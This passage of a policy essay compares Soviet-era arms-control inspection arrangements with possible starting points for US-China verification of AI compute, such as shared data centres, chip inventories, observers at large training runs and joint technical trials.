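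Soviet negotiators could also limit what inspectors saw by writing narrow rules. They did this most thoroughly in the 1976 protocol, which let observers measure an explosion from inside the hole but not look inside the canister that held the device. They accepted almost unlimited access in Antarctica. Access was generally narrower in more sensitive places. The German missions again don't fit the pattern well, though even there the Soviet command closed about a quarter of the country to them.

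Some of the narrow rules came from Washington, which kept visitors outside seabed structures to protect its microphones. A narrow rule was not always enough. A quota of two or three visits a year was small, but it might have let the Americans ask to go almost anywhere, whereas in 1985 Moscow drew up the list of reactors itself.

Reciprocity explains the German missions better than it explains the other cases. Either side could have retaliated if the other stopped its tours, which probably helps explain why the arrangement survived the killing of Major Nicholson. But Moscow got no right to inspect American ships in return for the checks off Cuba, and its allies admitted IAEA inspectors several years before West Germany came under the same safeguards.

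Equal inspection rights did not guarantee equal benefits. Open Skies was fully reciprocal, but Moscow had more to hide and refused it. Reciprocity worked best where both sides had similar things to observe, as in Germany.

### What Moscow got in return

Moscow usually wanted something it could not get without inspection. The clearest example is the 1976 treaty, because Washington would not allow large group explosions unless someone measured each charge. Off Cuba, Moscow needed to end a naval blockade and could not persuade Castro to admit inspectors.

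A test ban was valuable to Moscow too, yet Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in 1963, and Brezhnev's negotiators refused compulsory ones in 1977. One difference is that Khrushchev could settle for a partial ban that needed no inspectors. Satellites later let Brezhnev avoid inspectors in the missile talks as well. There was no good substitute for on-site instruments when a row of nuclear charges was fired almost together. So the size of the gain may have mattered less than whether Moscow could get most of it without inspections.

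Moscow's concern for its reputation fits the 1985 agreement best, which helped answer the charge of double standards. But Moscow faced the same charge in 1967 and did not match the American and British offers. A government could also improve its reputation by offering inspections it never expected to happen. Reputation may therefore explain some Soviet offers better than it explains the access Moscow actually gave.

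None of these explanations covers every case. In most of the accepted arrangements, though, Soviet officials could predict fairly well what the visitors would learn. They knew what was in their Antarctic huts, chose which reactors to offer for inspection, and kept the inner covers on the missiles, but they could not have predicted where a test-ban inspector would ask to go.

### When reassurance is dangerous

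*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a theory of why this would matter. Two rivals that match each other's weapons often end up much poorer and no safer, so both should prefer an agreement not to arm. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, so fear of cheating cannot fully explain why rivals rarely make such agreements. The paper argues that states refuse such open inspection because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also learn how to defeat them in a war.

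In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon while another watches it. If we ignore the discount the model applies to future gains, the first state will keep an agreement when:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' combined savings from the agreement, G is what a state that cheats would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, since the agreement collapses if the programme succeeds or is detected. The right side is its expected gain.

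If the weapon is very useful or quick to build, the right side grows and the chance of detection has to be higher. Deterring cheating therefore requires a minimum amount of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

Inspection also has an upper limit, called the security requirement. Beyond it, the inspecting state has learned so much that it would do better to attack or start arming than to keep the agreement. Suppose Washington needs at least a 40 per cent chance of detecting a secret programme, and Moscow can safely allow inspections that give Washington up to a 60 per cent chance. Both could accept any arrangement that puts the chance between those figures. If the inspectors also went through missile bases, Moscow's limit might fall to 20 per cent, and no arrangement would work.

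In the model, two states could always reach an agreement if inspectors learned nothing militarily useful, however tempting it was to cheat. Real inspectors nearly always learn something, so whether states can agree depends heavily on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman call secrets "colocated" when an inspector checking something else is likely to see them.

Both governments understood that inspection could expose military secrets. A 1951 CIA report, described in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets. The analysts thought the Soviet Union would "gain heavily" in atomic research, while the United States would learn more about general conditions in a closed country. A 1959 Soviet disarmament proposal described a "contradiction" between the need to admit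 inspectors to military sites and the fear that what they learned would be used against the host before disarmament was complete.

### Which cases the theory predicts

The theory fits Antarctica well, because the stations had few secrets to expose. Coe and Vaynman see Soviet acceptance there as a sign that Moscow's refusals elsewhere did not come from ideology or unfamiliarity with inspection. The theory also helps explain why Moscow refused to open civilian reactors in 1967 but agreed in 1985, when it could exclude any that did military work.

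Off Cuba, the Americans photographed missiles that were being moved elsewhere, so the photographs could not help them target the missiles. The 1976 protocol allowed the yield, which the treaty limited, to be checked without revealing the design of the device, which the treaty did not limit. The theory also fits the American refusal to open seabed structures to inspection, so it does not apply only to Soviet secrecy.

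The theory also predicts the best-known Soviet refusals, those of Open Skies and McCloy's 1961 plan. Both would have shown the Americans where Soviet weapons were.

The failed test-ban quota is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears. Moscow's maximum was below Washington's minimum, but Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and some American experts would have settled for the Soviet figure. If politicians can raise or lower the minimum, it is easy to conclude after any failed negotiation that the two sides' requirements must have been incompatible.

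The German missions are the hardest case. They were not checking an arms limit, so the theory does not strictly cover them, but they did expose the Soviet army to its most likely enemy. Moscow may have put up with this because a government that was not planning to attack might want its rivals to see that its troops were only rotating. Coe and Vaynman set this possibility aside because, they argue, a state would publish any information that helped it. But NATO would have had more reason to trust what its own officers saw while driving around uninvited than a Soviet announcement.

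The theory also leaves out a Soviet motive that American officials noticed at the time. A secret 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Coe and Vaynman quote, said that Moscow's main worry about inspectors was military vulnerability, but that Soviet leaders also had a "fundamental objection" to any authority on their territory that they did not control. That objection would apply even to a power station with no secrets, and could explain why the border mattered so much.

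In 1976 Brezhnev signed an agreement that allowed inspections on Soviet territory, and another, with the IAEA, was in force by June 1985. Coe and Vaynman therefore overstate their case when they write that the Soviet Union accepted no such agreement before the late 1980s. Both agreements still fit their argument, since each kept inspectors away from the most sensitive things nearby.

A trusted outsider might solve the problem by checking a site and reporting only whether the host had kept its word. But Coe and Vaynman note the risk that a rival's spies will infiltrate the inspecting body, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s. In most of the Soviet cases the inspectors worked openly for rival governments, so neutrality was not essential. Neutrality may have helped at the reactors, where the inspectors worked for the IAEA.

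Iraq also shows how easily a refusal can mislead. Saddam Hussein kept inspectors out of his palaces and the offices of his security service because what they learned could have helped the Americans overthrow him. He had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

### How much the comparison can prove

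There are only nine cases, and the conditions that might explain them tend to occur together. In Antarctica, Moscow had harmless stations, a site far from home, equal rights and a good reason to want the treaty, and we cannot tell which of these it needed in order to accept inspection. Comparing the reactors in Czechoslovakia with those in the Soviet Union is useful because they differ in fewer ways, but we have no similar comparison for reciprocity or reputation.

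The cases are also not independent. The Americans copied the Antarctic rule when they drafted the Moon rule, and the Soviet delegation copied the Moon rule when it drafted its seabed treaty. Counting these as three separate Soviet decisions in favour of inspection would be a mistake.

The table also leaves out many proposals that failed for reasons unconnected with inspection. SIPRI describes a 1947 Soviet plan for an international commission with extensive powers to inspect nuclear plants, although Moscow still wanted all nuclear weapons destroyed before the commission began work. Coe and Vaynman report that during talks in the 1960s on freezing the number of missiles, the Soviet side proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. They presume that Moscow wanted to catch American cheating. Nobody tested the proposal, but if Soviet leaders meant it, they were willing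 to open far more sensitive places than the accepted cases suggest.

The largest gap is in the Soviet records, which makes it much harder to establish why Moscow accepted inspection than what it accepted. The archives of the General Staff, which planned the country's defence, are still closed, as Savranskaya and Blanton note in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*. For most of these cases, the evidence about Soviet motives comes from American diplomats and intelligence analysts, or from Soviet officials' memoirs written decades later.

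### Whether small exceptions led to larger ones

In early 1960 there was some reason to think that inspection would spread. In 1959 the Soviet Union had signed the Antarctic Treaty and accepted the idea of a yearly quota of test-ban inspections. If visits to the Antarctic stations went smoothly, the two governments might gain enough confidence to try similar inspections in more important places.

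The visits went smoothly, but the hopes were not met. In November 1961, before any American had inspected a Soviet station, Moscow proposed a test ban with no inspections. The next two treaties modelled on the Antarctic Treaty, for the Moon and the seabed, had weaker inspection rules, even though the American delegation cited the good experience in Antarctica in arguing for access to lunar bases.

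The 1976 protocol has a better claim to be a precedent, because its 1990 replacement kept the cable method and applied it to much smaller explosions. But that replacement took fourteen years. In 1977, when Warnke was hoping to build on the treaty, the Soviet delegation to the test-ban talks refused to consider any compulsory inspection. In 1985 SIPRI was still calling the arrangements for observers "precedent-setting" but untested. By 1990 the negotiators had a detailed text to start from, the joint experiment of 1988 had shown that the method worked, and the Soviet leader now wanted inspections.

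### The missile treaty of 1987

The INF Treaty, which covered intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspection on a much larger scale than any earlier agreement. From 1 July 1988 the United States had 60 days to inspect 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany with teams of ten, according to Harahan, in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's missile plants. In the first full year, the two countries could carry out more than 340 inspections. The Americans expected to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year, whereas in 1980 they had inspected six Antarctic stations with a team of five.

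In the accounts of the Soviet debate in Coe and Vaynman, officials did not argue from their experience of earlier inspections, as we might expect if small exceptions had gradually led to this treaty. In the late summer of 1986 Eduard Shevardnadze, who had replaced Gromyko as foreign minister, began to argue openly with the military that American demands for inspection were harmless enough. At a Politburo meeting that August, one of Gorbachev's advisers said that inspections in Europe would let the Soviet Union learn more about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would find the Soviet divisions there weak and disorganised and would "see all that shame", but the civilian members outvoted him.

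Shevardnadze later wrote that resistance to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". He was defending his own policy, but Akhromeyev's remark supports him. Gorbachev and his allies had decided that inspectors would embarrass the army without making the country much easier to attack. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they had raised their estimate of how much inspection was safe.

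In September 1986, a month after the meeting, the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 European countries agreed to let small teams of officers inspect one another's large military exercises. The host had no right to refuse. Only five such inspections took place in 1987, but the agreement was an exception on military ground that came before the missile treaty. It also came eighteen months after Gorbachev took power, so it cannot show that the older exceptions had changed Soviet policy.

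Some of the rethinking had begun before Gorbachev. Savranskaya and Blanton show that by the mid-1970s Soviet military planners had privately concluded that a war in Europe would serve no useful purpose once it became nuclear. One study found that troops could not advance even 50 kilometres a day across a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation. Communist Party doctrine required victory, so the planners could not say this publicly. The General Staff, under Akhromeyev, drafted Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons. But Akhromeyev's objections that August suggest that a general could favour deep cuts in nuclear weapons and still dislike inspectors. The change of leadership seems to have mattered more to Soviet acceptance of inspection than the military's change of mind.

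Gorbachev's negotiators soon went further than the Americans wanted. In March 1987 they proposed inspections at any time and place, an idea Washington had put forward in the early 1980s. American officials had worried little about the risk to their own secrets while they expected Moscow to say no. Now they had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into American factories. Some called it the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because inspectors could have demanded to see the plant where Kellogg's made breakfast cereal.

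The final treaty was more selective. One Soviet plant had made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American inspectors used a kind of X-ray scanner to measure the second stage without opening the canister. The 1976 protocol had followed the same principle, but there is no sign that the later method came from it. An American weapons laboratory developed the scanner after the first missile talks broke down in 1983.

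Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that a new leader makes a closely monitored agreement more likely even if nobody knows whether he is a reformer. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in signing anything, but once it is less sure, an agreement becomes worth the risk, provided there are enough inspectors to limit the danger. In September 1987, when Reagan's advisers met him in Miami to settle the American position on inspection, they were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to co-operate.

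Her argument fits some of the earlier history. SIPRI dates the first clear softening of the Soviet position to the change of leadership after Stalin's death in 1953, and two years later Moscow proposed its control posts at ports and railway junctions. But Khrushchev was well established when he accepted inspection in Antarctica, and Brezhnev had led the country for more than eleven years when he agreed to observers at nuclear explosions. These small exceptions did not require a new leader, though a large one may have.

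In 1985, before the missile treaty, SIPRI thought that wider political changes were far more likely to alter attitudes to verification than the other way round. The treaty supports that view. But the earlier arrangements did provide experience. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the first director of the American agency that carried out the new inspections, had previously led the mission whose officers drove around East Germany watching the Soviet army.

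## Whether AI has similar low-stakes places to start

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed to inspect each other's data centres, where companies and governments train and run AI models.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. The two governments had last held such talks two years earlier, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants practical co-operation to continue alongside competition.

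On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set the system up (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

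In November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

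Nothing the two governments have announced would let either check what the other is doing. An alert goes out only if the country that had the incident chooses to report it. The military promise is even harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates which AI agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It rates rules on AI-enabled weapons as the hardest, with "very limited" verification today and "limited" verification in five years, so Trump and Xi began with a promise close to the hardest kind to verify.

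American motives may also worry Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials value the talks partly because they offer insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Soviet diplomats used to say that inspectors would gain similar insight into the Soviet Union.

### Five places to start

The Soviet cases suggest some less sensitive places to begin. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, often using many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

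| Possible start | Soviet-era parallel | What visitors would see | What secrets they might learn | Promise the visit would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre that rival states build together | Antarctica | All the equipment and software | Few, until members bring in their own data | That the centre does only agreed work |
| Data centres and exported chips in third countries | IAEA safeguards | Chips, delivery records and customer lists | Business secrets and customers' plans | That the chips have not gone to barred users |
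| Very large training runs | Peaceful nuclear explosions | Chips, power supply and meter readings | How fast the host can assemble computing power | That the run is no larger than declared |
| Civilian data centres on a list the host draws up | The 1985 agreement | Chips and records of their use | Customers' work and the centre's weak points | That the listed centres do only civilian work |
| Joint technical trials | Seismic research before the test ban | Test equipment and invented data | Weaknesses in the measuring methods | None, since the trial tests only the method |

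### A shared data centre

A new data centre that rival governments designed and guarded together would be the closest match to an Antarctic station. Neither side would have secrets there when it opened, so each could let the other's engineers examine every chip and cable. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify agreements to pool resources, because members of a joint institution usually learn enough to see whether anyone is misusing what is shared. Most such agreements have concerned fairly minor matters, but the European Coal and Steel Community, which they also mention, dealt with industries that countries needed for war.

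A shared centre would not by itself reveal anything about data centres elsewhere, just as a night at Vostok told Americans nothing about Soviet missile bases. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests how it could help. Suppose China wants to show that a model it trained at home used no more than an agreed amount of computing:

1. During training, special hardware in the Chinese data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a code that identifies the records of the run without revealing them. If anyone changes the records later, they no longer match the code.
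2. China brings the records to the shared centre, where both sides have already inspected the machines. A program confirms that the records match the code.
3. An American program examines the records inside the centre and reports only whether the run stayed within the limit.

The Americans never see the records, and China never sees the details of the American test. If China knew the test in advance, it could cheat more easily by preparing a model to pass. The test may also contain dangerous knowledge, for example if it measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

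This method has an advantage over human inspectors, who cannot forget a secret they have seen. Both governments can read a program before it runs and make sure it keeps only the agreed answer.

But a hidden data centre would produce no codes to check. Companies already use confidential computing hardware, which protects data while it is being processed, but Harack doubts that present versions could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He and his colleagues think better equipment could make it possible to check compliance with rules on data centre computing within a few years.

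Washington might also object to putting advanced chips where Chinese engineers could study them. In November the best chip China could buy under American rules was Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne describes as second-tier. The centre could use that chip or an older one, since checking records should need far less computing power than training a leading model. The centre would also have to be in some country, whose government could cut off the electricity or seize the building. Access was easier to arrange in Antarctica because it had no owner that both superpowers recognised.

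### Chips in other countries

Inspectors could instead visit data centres in countries that import advanced chips. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI version of each of 24 tools the IAEA uses. One such version is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, like the list of nuclear material that a plant reports to the agency.

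Inspectors could check the list with the same calculation that the IAEA uses for nuclear material, and chips are easier to count than plutonium. If a data centre starts the year with 40,000 chips, receives 10,000 and sends 2,000 away, it should have 48,000 left. If inspectors find 45,500, someone has to explain what happened to the other 2,500.

But a forbidden customer can use a chip where it is by renting it over the internet. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a Reuters review of more than 50 public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. Inspectors would therefore need to know who was using the chips as well as where they were, and customer records are much more sensitive than a count of chips.

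It is also unclear what promise these inspections would check. Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany, so both could support inspectors there. The United States is currently trying to keep its best chips away from China, and if inspectors enforced that policy, Beijing would see them as working against China.

The two governments would need a different aim, such as making sure that nobody secretly uses data centres in third countries for very large training runs. Even then, the host countries might complain, as West Germany once did, that they had to admit inspectors while the strongest powers did not. Washington and Beijing could partly answer this complaint by opening some of their own civilian data centres to inspectors.

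Krawec rates hardware lists as unlikely soon because they need an international body with the power to demand them. She is more hopeful about a public database of company announcements, research papers, patents and hardware shipments, since researchers could build one without any government's permission. The database would miss whatever governments and companies kept secret.

### Observers at the largest training runs

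Daley considers a demanding agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. A joint technical body would check records of chip use and ask for access if something looked wrong. A more modest version could follow the 1976 rules on peaceful nuclear explosions by sending observers only to the largest declared runs.

**An illustration with invented figures.** The size of a run is:

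total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Companies would not have to report runs smaller than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Above that, inspectors' access would increase with the declared size of the run.

| Declared size, in units | What the host reports beforehand | Observers | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
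| 1–3 | Place, starting date and total size | None | Nothing |
| 3–10 | Also the number and type of chips and the length of the run | Only if both governments agree | The chips |
| 10–30 | The same | By right | Also the total computation |
| Above 30 | The same | By right | Also links to other data centres |

Suppose an American company plans a run that uses 150,000 chips for 120 days, or about 10.4 million seconds. Each chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The total is about 12.4 units, so Chinese observers may come.

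The observers could count the chips and read a meter on the power supply. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, the declared run should need about 225 megawatts. A reading of 450 megawatts would suggest that the company was running twice as many chips as it had declared, though the company might say the extra chips were being used for other customers. To measure the computation, the observers could attach sealed recording devices to the machines.

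They would have no right to see the training data, the company's software or the finished model. The 1976 rules protected the design of the explosive in the same way. As under those rules, the company could choose one of two identical sets of recording devices for use and take the other apart to look for hidden transmitters.

A company could try to avoid observers by splitting the run among five data centres. If each did 2.5 units of work, the total would be 12.5, but each centre would only have to report the place, date and size of its own share. The 1976 treaty dealt with a similar problem by counting explosions as one group if they were close enough in place and time.

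Distance would be a poor test for AI. Harack and colleagues assume that data centres far apart will be able to train a model together with little loss of efficiency. The rule would therefore have to cover the total work done on one model, wherever it took place. To check that total, observers might need to examine the traffic between data centres, which could reveal much about how the company works.

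The thresholds would also go out of date. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. After three years, a run of 1.25 units could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10 units today, but the run would be too small for observers to attend. The 1990 protocol on peaceful explosions lowered the thresholds set in 1976, but AI negotiators could not wait fourteen years. Daley adds that some models can gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer questions, without another training run.

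A larger difficulty is giving the host a reason to accept inspectors. In 1976 the Soviet Union accepted observers because the United States would not otherwise agree to large group explosions. No company or government now needs a rival's permission to train a large model, so neither country could offer that permission in exchange for access unless the two first agreed to some limit.

Daley answers that each side could gain early warning of what the other was doing. He thinks this might be enough if neither expects a small lead to last. But if the leading country thinks a temporary advantage could become permanent, it has little reason to give its rival any warning.

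If observers discovered an illegal run only after it ended, the host might already have copied the model. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenges. A violator might face closer inspection or lose access to the other side's market.

### Civilian data centres opened by choice

Each government could also copy the Soviet agreement of 1985 and list some civilian data centres that inspectors may visit. The inspectors might compare the chips with an inventory and check that no one is using them for military work. They could also learn which customers use the centre and how often its equipment fails, so governments would probably list centres where revealing this would do little harm.

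The main weakness of letting countries choose which sites to open to inspection is that they can leave out the most sensitive ones, as Moscow did with its plants in 1985. China could list a university computing centre and leave out every data centre that its army used, and the United States could do the same.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, still sees value in starting with an incomplete system. Officials could learn what inspections cost and which secrets they expose. Governments could also pass laws letting inspectors in, which would matter in the United States because private companies own many of the data centres. If governments later wanted a serious agreement, they could then fix the system's gaps more quickly.

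Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones. The IAEA at first inspected mostly research reactors and later covered all declared nuclear material in many countries. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

This shows that weak systems can grow, but not that they usually do. The easy visits in Antarctica did not lead to strong inspection rules for the Moon or the seabed. A weak system can also give false reassurance. The IAEA's earlier safeguards focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments strengthened the system only after they discovered this.

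Many AI companies already voluntarily publish a "system card" with a new model, describing the model's abilities and risks and how the company tested it. Krawec suggests adding summaries of computing use and reports of misuse. These would be much less intrusive than foreign inspectors, but outsiders would have to take most of the figures on trust.

### Trials before a treaty

Governments could test inspection methods together without opening any real data centre. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive nuclear test ban. Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before a political agreement.

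In a simple AI trial, one team could train twenty small models on a test cluster and secretly let three of them exceed an agreed limit. A second team would then have to identify those three using only the readings from sealed meters. If it caught two and wrongly accused one of the other seventeen, both governments would have some evidence about how often the method fails.

A third team could try to learn as much as possible about the models from the same readings. If it could work out how the models were designed, the readings would reveal too much. Daley says that recent research has found ways to measure and reduce this kind of leakage in six narrow tasks, but has not shown that these methods would work against a hostile government.

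Some of the technology already works between friendly organisations. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have tested a system in which participants inspected a program together and ran it on private data from several organisations. Harack thinks this approach is ready for wide use on commercial models. Researchers have also studied methods such as tamper-proof chips, human inspectors and digital signatures, according to Krawec, who cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues.

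Trials could show a potential cheat what the instruments fail to detect, so Daley suggests that a trusted panel keep the sensitive details secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Joint research could also become a substitute for an agreement. The seismologists took twenty years, which would be far too long for AI, so Daley proposes short trials that the two countries could first run separately or through unofficial groups.

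This is probably the closest of the five ideas to current policy, since Bessent already wants to exchange testing methods. But he was talking about tests of whether a model is safe to release. Checking whether a government has kept a promise is a different problem, because the government may be trying to cheat.

Both countries would also need officials who can do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, support from the two leaders will produce only "a channel rather than a process". Unofficial co-operation has begun. On 24 November 2026 a group that included Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues), which argues that verification could let the two countries work together on a wider range of risks.

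### One building, several uses

An Antarctic station was far from any missile factory, but harmless and sensitive AI work may run on the same machines. A data centre could serve a medical company in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. An inspector who only counts the chips cannot tell what they are used for, and one who looks more closely may learn military secrets.

Daley explains the problem using work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses. They consider how easily an outsider can distinguish the two uses, and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian purpose, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

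AI falls somewhere in between. A large data centre is easier to find than a fermenter because it needs a lot of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. But its operators can change what it is used for without visibly changing the building. Inspectors checking only the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country could gather computing power in an emergency and which data centres its security agencies used.

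As in Coe and Vaynman's theory, the information that reassures one side may make the other less safe. Daley adds that attempts to solve this can make it worse:

1. The host fears spying, so it gives inspectors less information.
2. The other country becomes less certain that the host is obeying the agreement.
3. Opponents of the agreement in that country use the doubt to demand more access.
4. The demand makes the host more afraid of spying.

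Better monitoring may not break the cycle. A program that can find a forbidden training run in a large set of electricity readings may also reveal when a laboratory plans to release its next model. The host has to worry about future programs too, because its rival can store the readings and analyse them again years later.

The argument is plausible, and the test-ban talks of the early 1960s support part of it. After Moscow refused foreign seismic stations, the Americans wanted larger search areas. But they also came to ask for fewer inspections, so the cycle does not always run in one direction. The 1976 protocol shows that negotiators can sometimes arrange to measure one thing without revealing another beside it.

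Daley wants AI monitoring to work in the same way, with the host able to check what the instruments collected, what the inspectors kept and whom they told. He admits that nobody yet knows whether this is possible against a powerful state. Baker is more optimistic, at least about large data centres. He thinks that with enough preparation the main difficulties would be no worse than those that governments managed in nuclear arms control. His case depends on engineers developing inspection methods that protect private data.

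Governments could also keep the sensitive work elsewhere. Harack and colleagues advise placing AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. A new civilian data centre would be easier to keep separate than an existing one with military customers.

### What 99 compliance mechanisms show

The Soviet cases are few, so a larger group is useful. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used the database to study 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

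In treaties with only two parties, the two sides inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95 per cent, according to *Who Watches?* by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues. In treaties with more members, international bodies carried out about 47 per cent of the checks. The paper counts 31 agreements rather than 33, although it uses the same 99 mechanisms.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore probably start with each country using its own inspectors. Checks in many third countries would be more likely to need an international body, as nuclear safeguards did. This is only a tendency, since the Antarctic Treaty has many members and they inspect one another directly.

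International bodies also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as governments that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think remote monitoring would suit AI. They propose continuous monitoring of things like electricity use and chip exports, with visits when something looks unusual.

They also want some inspections to start automatically. Governments are often reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful friend, but a meter reading could trigger an inspection without any government making an accusation. International bodies handled 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the data, though they were responsible for only about a fifth of all the mechanisms. Automatic inspections would still need carefully chosen triggers, because a data centre might use more electricity for an innocent reason.

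Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison with AI. Inspectors looking for a nerve agent can check whether it is present, but AI inspectors may have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. AI also changes every six to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need frequent revision. Recruitment would be hard too, because inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

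In a related study, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter checks. They gave each of 31 agreements a score out of 100, based on factors such as the number of checks and how much inspectors could see.

| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| Open Skies treaty, signed after the Cold War | 36.5 |
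| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. The biological weapons treaty, for example, covers one of the most dangerous technologies on the list but has very little verification. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. They expect AI agreements to rely mostly on reporting and on checks triggered by particular events, because governments will resist deeper access.

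Treaties score higher when they use many different checks, so a simple treaty with one very strong right can look weak. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17.4, although its inspectors can enter any station at any time. The database also leaves out talks that failed, so it can show how governments designed inspections once they had agreed to a treaty, but not which concessions would have rescued the test-ban talks of 1963.

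### The case for not trying

Dodge and Hochberg think looking for a low-stakes start is a mistake. They argue that China would cheat on any AI agreement, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They add that China would gain simply by slowing down the country in the lead. They recommend denying China chips, manufacturing tools and access to cloud services instead.

They also think arms control does not suit AI. Traditional agreements count weapons and cap their number, but the same AI model can write a legal document, help a criminal steal passwords and assist a biologist without any change an inspector could see. They conclude that neither computing time nor the finished models are "amenable to inspections or ceilings". The AI model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument, and the two authors edited it.

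That claim is too strong for computing time. Chips are physical objects that use electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves want governments to control where chips go and who can rent them. That also requires finding smuggled chips and customers who hide their identities. Dodge and Hochberg could correctly answer that the United States can enforce export controls without trusting China, but they also complain that current enforcement has many gaps.

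Their case is stronger for finished models. Anyone can copy a model and move it to another data centre, so counting copies would be nearly impossible. But none of the five starting points requires counting models or capping their number. Observers at a training run would check its declared size, and a joint trial would not limit anything.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping arms control agreements. Baker, by contrast, writes that most observers think Washington and Moscow largely complied with their treaties limiting nuclear weapons, and that the strongest inspection systems had no known major failures. Those systems allowed far more access than any of these five starting points would.
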